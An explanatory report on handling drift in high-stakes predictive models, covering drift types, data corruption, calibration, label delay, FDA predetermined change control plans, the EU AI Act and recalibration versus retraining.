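# Whether to retrain, roll back or halt a high-stakes model after drift

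## What drift is and what can be done about it

Hospitals, lenders and other institutions use predictive models, which are programs that use data about a person to estimate how likely an outcome is. A hospital's model may use pulse, temperature and blood tests to estimate whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A lender's model estimates whether an applicant will repay. Developers fit such a model to past records and test it on records they held back, and a regulator or an internal committee approves it based on those tests. The model then normally stays the same while patients, borrowers, equipment and rules change. Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them that makes the model fit its setting less well.

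Operators of a drifting model can keep it and monitor it, correct its scores, retrain it on newer data, return to an earlier version, or stop using it. Retraining is the hardest of these to judge because it can fix a known fault and also change the model's output on cases nobody has reviewed.

A hypothetical hospital group uses a sepsis alert that covers 10,000 admissions a month, 500 of them with sepsis. When the hospitals approved the alert, it caught 400 of the 500 cases and missed 100. After drift, it catches 350 and misses 150, so drift accounts for 50 more missed cases a month.

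### Kinds of drift

Statisticians describe a model's setting by the joint distribution of its inputs, X, and the outcome, Y. Drift can change P(X), the mix of inputs; P(Y), how common the outcome is; or P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome among people with the same inputs. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) calls these covariate, target and concept drift. The paper gives the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and collects clinical cases of each type of drift.

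A model's inputs can change even when the patients do not. In one breast-screening case that Rotalinti and colleagues describe, a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and an unchanged AI model tripled the share of women it flagged for recall. In lending, the change usually comes from the business itself, as when a bank starts selling loans through a new channel and attracts different applicants. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, points out that such a change of mix can lower a model's overall performance figure even if the model works as well as before within each product.

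The outcome can also become more or less common. COVID-19 raised the rate of pneumonia, which disrupted models fitted to earlier years. In credit, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15.6% of the 2013 loans in its data from the US online lender LendingClub defaulted, compared with 23.3% of the 2016 loans.

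A change in the relation between input and outcome is more fundamental, because the pattern the model learned no longer holds. Vaccination changed this relation for models of COVID-19 mortality, since the same infection in a patient of the same age now carried a smaller risk of death. In lending, if rents rise steeply, applicants with the same income and debts as last year's will default more often, and a model that uses only income and debts cannot account for the increase. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) traced year-to-year shifts of this sort in a lending dataset, alongside changes in who the borrowers were.

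The categories overlap. *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying such shifts, classifies the effect of hospitals adopting a new definition of sepsis as concept shift, while Rotalinti and colleagues discuss differing sepsis definitions under target drift. Both classifications are reasonable, because a new definition changes how many patients count as septic and also which ones. It is more useful for operators to find out what happened than to debate which category it belongs to.

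### Data corruption

A fault in the data pipeline can produce the same symptoms even when nothing in the world has changed. For example, if a laboratory renames a field, the model may receive blanks where it used to receive white-cell counts. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) defines data corruption as an upstream fault that alters the observed inputs but not the relation the model should learn. Adapting the model to corrupted data is therefore "an error rather than a repair".

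On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the large US credit bureaus, changed the code on a scoring server. Some models then began to calculate date-based inputs, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), found that the error lasted until 8 April. According to Equifax's analysis, it lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by 10 points or more. Equifax also sold some of the faulty inputs, so scores that other firms calculated from them may have been wrong too. A lender buying that data could have seen a sudden change in its applicants' records when the applicants themselves had not changed.

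Retraining on corrupted data makes matters worse. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* recounts a case drawn from an outage at Google, where engineers trained a model every day on the previous day's data. A data-fetching call temporarily failed for part of the traffic and returned −1, an error code. Since −1 was also a legitimate value for that field, everything looked normal. The bad values passed into the next day's training data, so the model learned to predict them and did worse on the affected traffic. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) describes a starker hypothetical, in which a broken sensor turns 80% of the labels in one batch into noise, and retraining on that batch leaves the operator worse off than doing nothing.

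The mammography update is a borderline case. The machines were working as intended and would go on producing the new images, so resetting the model's decision threshold was a proper fix. If the update had been a bug that the manufacturer withdrew a week later, the same adjustment would have been a mistake.

### Sensitivity, false alarms, ranking and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model catches. The invented alert's sensitivity fell from 80% (400 of 500 cases) to 70% (350 of 500). A false alarm is an alert on a patient who does not have the condition. Lowering the score at which the alert fires raises both sensitivity and the number of false alarms, so neither figure is very useful without the other.

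Two further measures concern the scores themselves, before any threshold turns them into alerts. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed rates: among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. A model can lose calibration with no change in AUROC. If every predicted risk were twice as high as it should be, the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

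*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) documented the split in two German hospitals. The researchers trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on earlier years, then ran them on records from later ones, up to 2021. AUROC showed no significant change between years for any condition at either hospital. Calibration held for kidney injury but shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the other. The sepsis figures from the hospital with the larger shift were these:

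| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis (%) | 1.67 | 1.49 | 1.24 | 1.66 |
| Stays with an alert (%) | 11.86 | 13.12 | 14.65 | 17.17 |
| AUROC (%) | 96.29 | 96.37 | 95.45 | 95.55 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, yet alerts rose from about 119 to 172 per 1,000 stays. Fewer than 17 patients per 1,000 had sepsis, so nearly all the added alerts must have been false alarms. The researchers suspected that longer patient records, which contained more observations, caused the increase. They guessed that coding practice partly explained the calibration results, because the labels for sepsis and delirium came from discharge codes, while those for kidney injury came from laboratory criteria.

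The study also found no significant loss of clinical usefulness, measured by net benefit, which weighs caught cases against false alarms at a chosen exchange rate. This is a fair reason not to treat every calibration shift as an emergency, but it is weaker reassurance than it sounds. At that hospital's sepsis threshold, a predicted risk of about 2.7%, net benefit counts one caught case as worth about 36 false alarms, so even a large rise in false alarms changes the result only slightly. The nurses who answer the alerts might choose a different rate. The study was also retrospective, so no one was responding to the alerts.

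Later evidence from live systems is less reassuring. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered them. The sepsis model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.80 in validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 afterwards. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. Calibration therefore worsened before ranking did. The one imaging model in the group lost more ranking ability than the others but less calibration, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

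### Label delay

All of these measures depend on knowing what happened to the patient or borrower, which becomes known only some time after the prediction. This wait is called the label delay. In Kopanitsa's four systems, staff could confirm a transfer to intensive care within one to three days and a sepsis diagnosis within 3 to 14 days, while diagnoses in outpatient clinics took two to eight weeks. The invented hospital group might therefore not learn the full count of a month's missed cases until two weeks after the month ended.

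Lenders wait far longer because a borrower can default as late as the last year of a loan. A lender may need a year or more to know how a batch of loans is turning out, and counting only the settled loans before then distorts the default rate. Suppose that halfway through their term, 10 of 100 loans have defaulted, 20 borrowers have repaid early and 70 are still paying. The default rate among settled loans is 10 in 30, or 33%, although only 10 of the 100 loans have failed. The LendingClub data left out unsettled loans, so Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise from 15.6% to 23.3% was real and how much came from newer loans having had less time to settle.

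Because of label delay, a lender's newest loans with known outcomes may date from before the drift. A model retrained on them would relearn the old patterns.

Operators can count some warning signs as they occur, such as missing inputs, late data and alerts, without waiting for outcome labels. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* checks for corrupted inputs this way. In Kopanitsa's systems, loss of calibration was much more strongly associated with missing inputs than with changes in patient demographics (standardised coefficients of −0.38 and −0.04 for the sepsis model). These associations don't prove cause, but they make the data feed an obvious place to look while labels are still coming in.

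### The responses

Operators have five responses open to them, which differ in cost and speed as well as in what they alter:

- Keeping the current model and watching it more closely changes nothing in the software, but the original review did not cover the cases that drift has brought in.
- Recalibration adjusts the scores so that predicted risks match observed rates, often with a formula of one or two terms, and leaves the ranking alone; if the alert threshold stays put, somebody still has to check which patients now fall above it.
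- Retraining fits the model again on newer data and can change its output on any input, which leaves everything the new version does differently without review, including negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
- Rollback brings back an earlier version that reviewers once examined, though they examined it on the data of its own time.
- A halt takes the model out of use, for all cases or for some, and leaves the decision to a fallback such as a clinician, a loan officer or a simple rule, whose error rate under present conditions the institution may never have measured.

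Repairing a corrupted feed is separate from these responses because it restores the inputs the model was built for. The model's performance still warrants a check afterwards. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) recommends reassessing a model's performance claim after a change to the input mapping, just as after retraining or a new threshold.

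### Finding the cause first

The invented alert's fall from 400 caught cases to 350 could have several causes, each with a different remedy. If a laboratory field was renamed, the remedy is to fix the data feed. If all the scores dropped slightly, leaving some cases below a fixed threshold, recalibration can correct them. The hospitals may instead have adopted a wider definition of sepsis, which added patients whom the model ranks low. Recalibration cannot help there because it does not change the ranking, so retraining becomes the natural candidate. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, compare applying a standard fix regardless of cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a statistical description of a shift can be ambiguous about its source, so monitoring statistics may not identify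 the cause.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. With 500 sepsis cases a month and a true sensitivity of 80%, chance alone typically moves the number detected each month by about 9 either way, so a drop of 50 is too large to be chance. At a single hospital with 50 cases a month, the same proportional drop, from 40 detected cases to 35 or fewer, would happen by chance in roughly one month out of sixteen.

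Wang, who validates models at Citigroup, builds a procedure for credit models on this basis. It tracks how well a model's scores separate good borrowers from bad ones. If the separation falls by more than sampling noise can explain, the validator removes products that exist in only one of the two periods and adjusts for the changed mix of the rest. If part of the fall remains, the validator reweights the older borrowers to resemble the current ones and estimates how well the model would have separated them. Only the part still unexplained counts as deterioration of the model itself. A change in product mix may call for separate approval cutoffs, whereas real deterioration can mean rebuilding the model. Wang tested the method on simulated data, so its performance on real portfolios is not yet known.

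The LendingClub audit shows how diagnosing drift can avoid a retraining that would add little. Shoeibi and colleagues took models trained on 2013 loans and found an average gap of 7 to 8 percentage points between predicted and observed default rates on 2016 loans. Shifting all the scores by a single constant cut the gap to between 0.5 and 3 points. New models trained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers barely better than the old ones, with an average AUROC gain of 0.013. The evidence is limited because the constant came from 2016 outcomes that a lender would not have had in time, the models ranked poorly to begin with (AUROC near 0.65), and the audit responded clearly only to large artificial shifts. The researchers advise trying a usable recalibration before retraining, and retraining or escalating if calibration stays poor after the correction and a new model ranks much better. They present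 this as guidance that nobody has yet validated.

For clinical models, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first confirming that performance has fallen, then looking for changes in the patients or the measurements, and then reviewing how staff assign the labels. They do not claim that these steps always isolate one cause. A sepsis alert, for example, prompts earlier treatment, which changes the patients' readings, the tests that doctors order and the link between the two. No one has a reliable way to divide a loss of performance among such causes.

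A hospital may have to act on drift before it knows the cause. When drift is sudden and large in a system that diagnoses or triages patients, the MHRA group's paper allows for temporary suspension alongside an urgent investigation. For slow, small drift, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration are enough, according to the paper. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, presents retraining as an option once the root cause has been investigated, never as an automatic response to a shift.

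## The case for retraining under a plan approved in advance

When drift comes from a real change in patients or practice, retraining on newer data may be the best repair, but the manufacturer of a medical device often cannot release the retrained model right away. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the manufacturer has to wait for the agency's decision. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews and authorises the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

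The first argument for approving a plan in advance is that waiting for clearance prolongs the harm from drift. Suppose a manufacturer sells the invented sepsis alert as a medical device, and drift causes the hospitals to miss 50 more cases a month. If a new submission took six months to prepare and clear, they would miss 300 more cases in that time, assuming that retraining would have restored the alert's original sensitivity. The law firm Knobbe Martens says more generally that repeated submissions delay improvements and that a plan offers manufacturers a more predictable route.

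It also makes some sense to review the retraining method instead of each result, because the inputs, purpose and tests can stay the same while only the data and the fitted values change. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA says it wants to support "iterative improvement" while keeping "a reasonable assurance of device safety and effectiveness".

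The FDA authorises the plan before the retrained model exists, so nobody at the agency examines the version that reaches patients. The main protection against unreviewed behaviour is therefore the plan's tests, which the manufacturer runs itself.

### From the 2019 proposal to the current guidance

The FDA introduced PCCPs in a discussion paper in April 2019. According to Healthcare Dive, AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time, and the agency wanted a way for manufacturers to improve them in steps.

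Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA can attach conditions, including performance requirements and a duty to notify users if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The agency had accepted some plans before the law passed, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

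Section 515C covers every kind of device, with or without AI, and its use is voluntary. Jessica Paulsen of the FDA stressed both points to manufacturers in the agency's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). A company without a plan can still retrain its device and send in a new submission.

The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, released the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), a trade newsletter, says the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary of the reissued text for a law firm's clients, lists the same three parts of a plan and the same worked scenarios as the 2024 text. The guidance is not binding, but the statute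 and any plan the FDA has authorised are.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part is the Description of Modifications, which lists the changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable ones include retraining on new data of the same type to improve performance, making the device compatible with new equipment, and using it in a subgroup of patients for whom data were previously scarce. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out each update, and whether every hospital will get the same version. For the sepsis alert, one listed change might be to refit the model once a year on the latest two years of admissions, with the same inputs, to reduce false alarms without a material loss of sensitivity.

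The second part, the Modification Protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components.

The first part covers data management. The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data, establish which patients had the condition, and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. This separation matters more with every update. If developers reuse one test set and see the results each time, they can gradually fit the model to it, and the score stops being a fair estimate of performance on new patients. The FDA also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results reflect current patients and standards of care.

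For its retraining practices, the manufacturer then identifies which parts of the software may change, what will trigger retraining and how it will limit overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. Refitting a few coefficients is less likely to cause unexpected behavior than changing the structure of a neural network, and the FDA asks the manufacturer to justify each structural change.

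Performance evaluation determines whether the updated model may replace the current one, using criteria fixed in advance. The protocol specifies the study design, measures, statistical tests and pass marks. It must cover both what the update is meant to improve and what it is meant to leave unchanged, since a gain in sensitivity could come with an unacceptable number of false alarms.

The last component, update procedures, covers installation, communication with users and monitoring afterwards. One question the FDA suggests, which is directly relevant to unreviewed behaviour, is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data through the updated model and whether it has a plan to communicate clinically important differences. Unlike an average, rerunning the data would show which individual patients' results had changed.

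The third part of the plan, the Impact Assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then those of all the changes together. Two updates that are harmless separately may cause harm together. For example, if one update adds a new brand of monitor to the sepsis alert's inputs and another retrains the model, the retraining data may contain hardly any readings from the new brand.

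The manufacturer generates the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keeps it in its own records. If it later files a submission for another change, it has to summarise the updates made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. A significant departure from an authorised plan, however, generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

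### Drift as a trigger for retraining

A plan can name drift as a reason to retrain. The FDA gives observed drift in the data as one example of a trigger, along with a set quantity of new data and a fixed interval. The manufacturer still has to choose what to measure and how large a change should start the process. Because labels arrive late, it may have to monitor the model's inputs instead, and a shift in those may come from a fault in the data feed.

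Suppose the sepsis alert's plan triggers retraining whenever the distribution of white-cell counts moves by more than a set amount. If a laboratory renamed the field, that would trigger retraining, and software that retrained automatically would then learn from blanks. The FDA's questions on data quality offer some protection, because they cover missing values, completeness and the means of tracing data problems. The FDA also generally expects test data to come from different sites than the training data, which would help if the fault affected only one hospital. But in its questions about triggers, the FDA does not ask the manufacturer to establish the cause of drift before retraining. The protocol includes root-cause analysis only after an update has failed its tests, and the evidence on data corruption suggests it should come earlier.

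The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, although it acknowledges that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go. In a high-stakes setting, having a person review a drift trigger before retraining starts seems worth the small delay.

### Comparing an update with two earlier versions

The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified version. Each comparison can reveal a drop in performance that the other misses.

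Suppose the plan for the sepsis alert sets a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points, so an update can lose at most 2 points of sensitivity and still pass. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the version before it, five updates could each lose 2 points and pass, taking sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Comparing each update with the original as well would stop the decline at 78%. The comparison with the previous version is still needed, because if early updates had raised sensitivity to 88%, a comparison with the original alone would allow a sudden drop to 79%.

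Congress put a related safeguard into section 515C. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate" device already on the market. If the predicate had a PCCP, the manufacturer must compare its device with the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission, so updates the agency has never examined do not become the standard for other companies' devices.

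Drift makes the comparison with the original harder to interpret. The original sepsis alert caught 80% of cases at approval and catches 70% now. A retrained version that catches 75% would pass a test against the original model run on today's patients but fail one against the 80% recorded at approval. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, the description of the plan compares the update with the original device, while the description of the test refers to the baseline sensitivity. These two benchmarks differ once the setting changes.

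The manufacturer therefore needs to specify which comparison it means. If it reruns the original on current data, the pass mark falls as the original decays, and an update could pass while performing much worse than the device did when the FDA authorised it. If it keeps the old figure, an update can fail despite being the better of the two available models, because the patients have become harder to classify. A sensible plan might require an update to beat the current model on current data and stay above a fixed minimum, but if that minimum is 78%, the 75% version would still fail even if it beat the current model.

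### The patient monitor and other scenarios

The FDA uses several hypothetical devices to show the limits of what a plan allows. One is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when physiological instability begins. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

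In the first scenario, the manufacturer follows the protocol, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and records the change, but doesn't need to make a new submission.

The FDA does not give figures, so the ones here are invented. If the original model's sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 points, the test must show that the retrained model's sensitivity is no lower than 88%. Over 1,000 episodes of instability, a model at that limit would miss 120 instead of 100. The plan therefore accepts up to 20 more missed episodes per 1,000 in exchange for fewer false alarms. That may be worthwhile on a ward where staff have begun to ignore the alarm, but it is a clinical judgement, and the manufacturer and the FDA make it before either has seen the retrained model.

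In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model according to the protocol, hoping to raise sensitivity. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that the new version can predict instability before it begins, which the old version could not. The manufacturer wants to add this ability to the device's stated uses, but the plan contains no methods for testing predictions of a future state, so the FDA would require a new submission.

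In this case, retraining produced behaviour nobody had planned. The FDA's answer is partly reassuring, but it depends on the manufacturer noticing the new ability and wanting to advertise it. The scenario leaves open what should happen if the manufacturer installs the same model and makes no new claim. Nurses might then hear alarms for patients who still look stable, with no instructions on how to respond. A test that measured only overall sensitivity and false alarms might miss the new behaviour.

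The FDA draws the line similarly for other devices:

| Device | Retraining the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator software | Better settings for patients with a particular disorder, tested as planned | Retraining for the same purpose, but tested against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound aid | Higher sensitivity and specificity for abnormalities | A claim of better performance in some of the children it already covers |
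| X-ray software for feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity for misplaced tubes | Detection of a collapsed lung, learned from the same images |

The ultrasound example shows how strict the rule is. The patients are already within the device's indications and the change is an improvement, but the plan did not specify it.

The rule is less strict about individual cases. A retrained sepsis alert could catch 400 of 500 cases, as many as the original, yet miss up to 100 patients whom the original would have caught. A comparison of overall sensitivity would not show these negative flips. The FDA does ask about high-risk subgroups and known difficult cases, and a manufacturer could set a limit on negative flips in its protocol, but the FDA does not specifically recommend one in its guidance.

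### When an update fails

Under the FDA's recommendations, the protocol must state that if an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer will record the failure and will not put the update into use. But the manufacturer may run the test again if an investigation finds that the problem had nothing to do with the plan.

This rule prevents a bad update from replacing the current model, but it doesn't fix the current model. In the sepsis example, the hospitals would still have an alert that misses 150 cases a month. The manufacturer could try another retraining within the plan, or it could prepare a new submission and face the delay that the plan was supposed to avoid. The acceptance gate is a test of whether the new version is good enough to install, not whether the old one is still good enough to use. The second question is more urgent after a failed update because the quickest remedy has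 just failed.

An update can also pass its tests and then do badly in practice. The FDA raises rollback for that case, but only in the last of a long series of suggested questions in an appendix (4.d.9 in the 2024 text). There the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, if applicable. It notes that not every question will apply to every device. Brown and Szewczyk include rollback criteria in their summary of what a protocol should contain, so a manufacturer following their advice would treat these criteria as more than optional.

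A rollback plan can undo an update that made the device worse, but even a thorough one cannot undo drift, because the previous version may fit today's patients as badly as the current one, or worse. Some of the same questions cover how the manufacturer will respond to unexpected performance deficiencies and newly discovered risks. None is specifically about when it would advise hospitals to stop using the device, or what they should rely on in the meantime. Other parts of device law deal with recalls and reports of harm, but a hospital may not be able to learn from the device's PCCP when a drifted alert becomes unacceptable.

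### How many manufacturers use plans

Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In a JAMA Health Forum study, Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found PCCPs for 43 of them, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

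That figure depends on the period and the devices included. The researchers found the first plan in the third quarter of 2023, but Al-Faruque reports that the FDA accepted plans before the law of December 2022. Both accounts can be true if the earlier plans belonged to devices outside the study's period, or to devices without AI. A count that started earlier could find more plans but still report a lower percentage, because it would also include many older devices that never had one. A count of PCCPs for all devices would be higher still, because section 515C is not limited to AI. The 5.4% figure is also a poor forecast of future use, because the study's period includes almost two years before the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices.

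Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers remain unidentified. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that a company need not be large or practised to manage the process. Experts interviewed by MedTech Dive suggested that many manufacturers were uncomfortable with the framework or had not planned far enough ahead. A company that seldom updates its devices also has little reason to write a plan, and low uptake for that reason would not indicate a problem with PCCPs.

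The researchers looked for four elements in public information about the 43 plans. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were present for 72%, or about 31 plans. The gaps probably reflect limited disclosure more than missing content, since the FDA expects to see all three main parts before it authorises a plan and manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from public summaries. But a hospital choosing between two alerts would want to know what could change after purchase and what tests would apply, and it could not find all four elements for more than a quarter of these devices.

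Of the notification plans, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions. Only 33% used messages in the software itself, 30% used direct written messages to users and 18% used release notes. Some manufacturers used several methods. A nurse answering alerts on a night shift is unlikely to reread the instructions, so a plan that relies on labelling alone may leave the people most affected by an update unaware of it.

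These figures do not show how many of the 43 manufacturers have retrained under their plans, or whether patients fared better because of it. Without a record of outcomes, the case for PCCPs rests mostly on the argument about delay and on the quality of the tests. The FDA's experience also comes mainly from conventional machine-learning devices. In August, the FDA (2026) was still seeking public comment on devices built on generative AI.

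### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to lending as well as medicine. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification has much the same effect for other systems, because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment.

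The Act's requirements for a plan are less detailed than the FDA's. The Act requires a detailed description of the changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. It does not require a comparison with the original version or set out a procedure for an update that fails its tests.

An independent organisation called a notified body takes part in assessing most medical AI that counts as high-risk, but the Act lets the provider of a model that assesses individuals' creditworthiness carry out the assessment itself. A bank that develops its own credit model could therefore write the retraining plan, judge it adequate and later decide that an update fell within it. Supervisors can examine the documentation, but this is a much weaker form of advance approval than the FDA's, and the argument that a regulator has already reviewed the method does not apply.

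### Changes that nobody foresaw

One objection is that a plan can cover only the changes its writers foresaw, and the worst drift tends to be unexpected. A plan written in 2018 for a pneumonia model, for example, would not have listed COVID-19.

Regulators reply that the limit is deliberate. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, finalised its own principles for PCCPs in medical software. The forum confines PCCPs to changes within the software's original intended use, Al-Faruque reports, and asks for evidence throughout the device's life. If a plan allowed any change in response to any event, the regulator would in effect be giving up its review.

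A plan can also specify a change to the device without anyone having to predict the change in the world that calls for it, which weakens the objection. If the pneumonia model's plan allowed retraining on recent patients with the same inputs, the manufacturer could retrain the model during an unforeseen pandemic, provided that the updated model passed the tests and stayed within its intended use. The same plan could cover an ageing population or a new pattern of referrals, because many kinds of drift call for the same kind of retraining.

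The objection is stronger when drift changes the target itself. If the hospitals adopted a wider definition of sepsis, the manufacturer would have to retrain and test the alert against it. If the plan specified the old definition, the case would closely resemble the ventilator scenario in which a different reference standard required a new submission. The FDA does ask manufacturers whether the standard they use for updates will differ from the original, so a company could plan for a revised definition, but it could hardly specify tests for a definition that no one had yet written.

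The manufacturer could ask to amend the plan, but the FDA expects most amendments to need a new submission too. Until the agency decided, the hospitals would have only the drifted alert, the same alert with corrected scores, an older version or no alert.

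## The case for correcting the existing model without retraining it

Many clinical statisticians and bank risk managers would correct the current model's scores before considering retraining, even if they didn't need a regulator's approval. They prefer the smallest change that fixes the fault because reviewers have already examined the parts it leaves unchanged. If a hospital changes one number in its sepsis alert, staff can work out beforehand which patients the change will affect, whereas retraining the alert can change any patient's score.

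Correcting the existing model suits the way clinical models often fail. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested seven types of regression and machine-learning model that predicted death within 30 days and hospital-acquired kidney injury among patients admitted to US Veterans Affairs hospitals. All seven kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their calibration worsened. When a model still ranks patients well and only its predicted risks are wrong, a full refit to correct those risks could make the ranking worse.

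### From a new threshold to a full refit

The available corrections differ in how much of the model they change. Setting a new alert threshold changes the least, because it leaves the scores as they are. Next, the operator can change the intercept, which shifts all the scores up or down. A larger correction also rescales the slope, which spreads the scores out or draws them together. A full refit, which is retraining with the same inputs, changes the most.

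One formula covers the two middle rungs:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. To shift the intercept, the operator keeps b at 1 and changes a, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose sepsis has become more common and the odds have doubled at every level of predicted risk. Then a is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A patient with an old risk of 20% had odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Doubling the odds gives 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 0.5/1.5, or 33%, so the patient's risk less than doubles.

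To rescale the slope, the operator changes b. A value below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate, and a value above 1 does the opposite. The calibration slope that Kopanitsa measured for the sepsis model, 0.69, is the value of b that would correct it, usually together with a new a. The two corrections affect patients differently:

| Old risk | Doubled odds (a = 0.69, b = 1) | Halved slope (a = 0, b = 0.5) |
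|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% |

Both corrections move the 20% patient to 33%, but they move the 80% patient in opposite directions. An operator therefore needs outcomes for patients across the range of scores to tell which correction is right. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke models, used an intercept shift where the outcome might be more or less common than before, and a rescaled slope where the original model might have overfitted its training data. Rescaling assumes that the inputs still matter in the same proportions, even if all of them matter less than the model implies.

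*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied an intercept shift, a rescaling and a refit to a model that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. The intercept shift left the weight on every input unchanged, and the rescaling multiplied all the weights by about 0.74. The refit changed each weight separately. Male-factor infertility lowered a couple's predicted chance in the original model, with a weight of −0.101, but raised it in the refitted model, with a weight of +0.051. The new weight may well be right for the newer patients, but a doctor who had learned how the old model worked would have to learn the new one.

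Recalibration also works for models too complex to refit easily, because it can adjust the model's output directly. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside monitoring design in which a sustained rise in calibration error triggers a refit of only the final score adjustment, leaving the underlying models unchanged.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient correction

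Statisticians have turned the preference for small changes into a formal test. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster et al., 2017) describes one version, a closed testing procedure. The analyst first compares the existing model with a full refit on recent data. If the refit does not fit significantly better, the existing model stays. Otherwise, the analyst compares the refit with an intercept shift, then with a rescaled slope, and adopts the first correction that the refit does not significantly outperform. The refit replaces the existing model only if it fits significantly better than both corrections.

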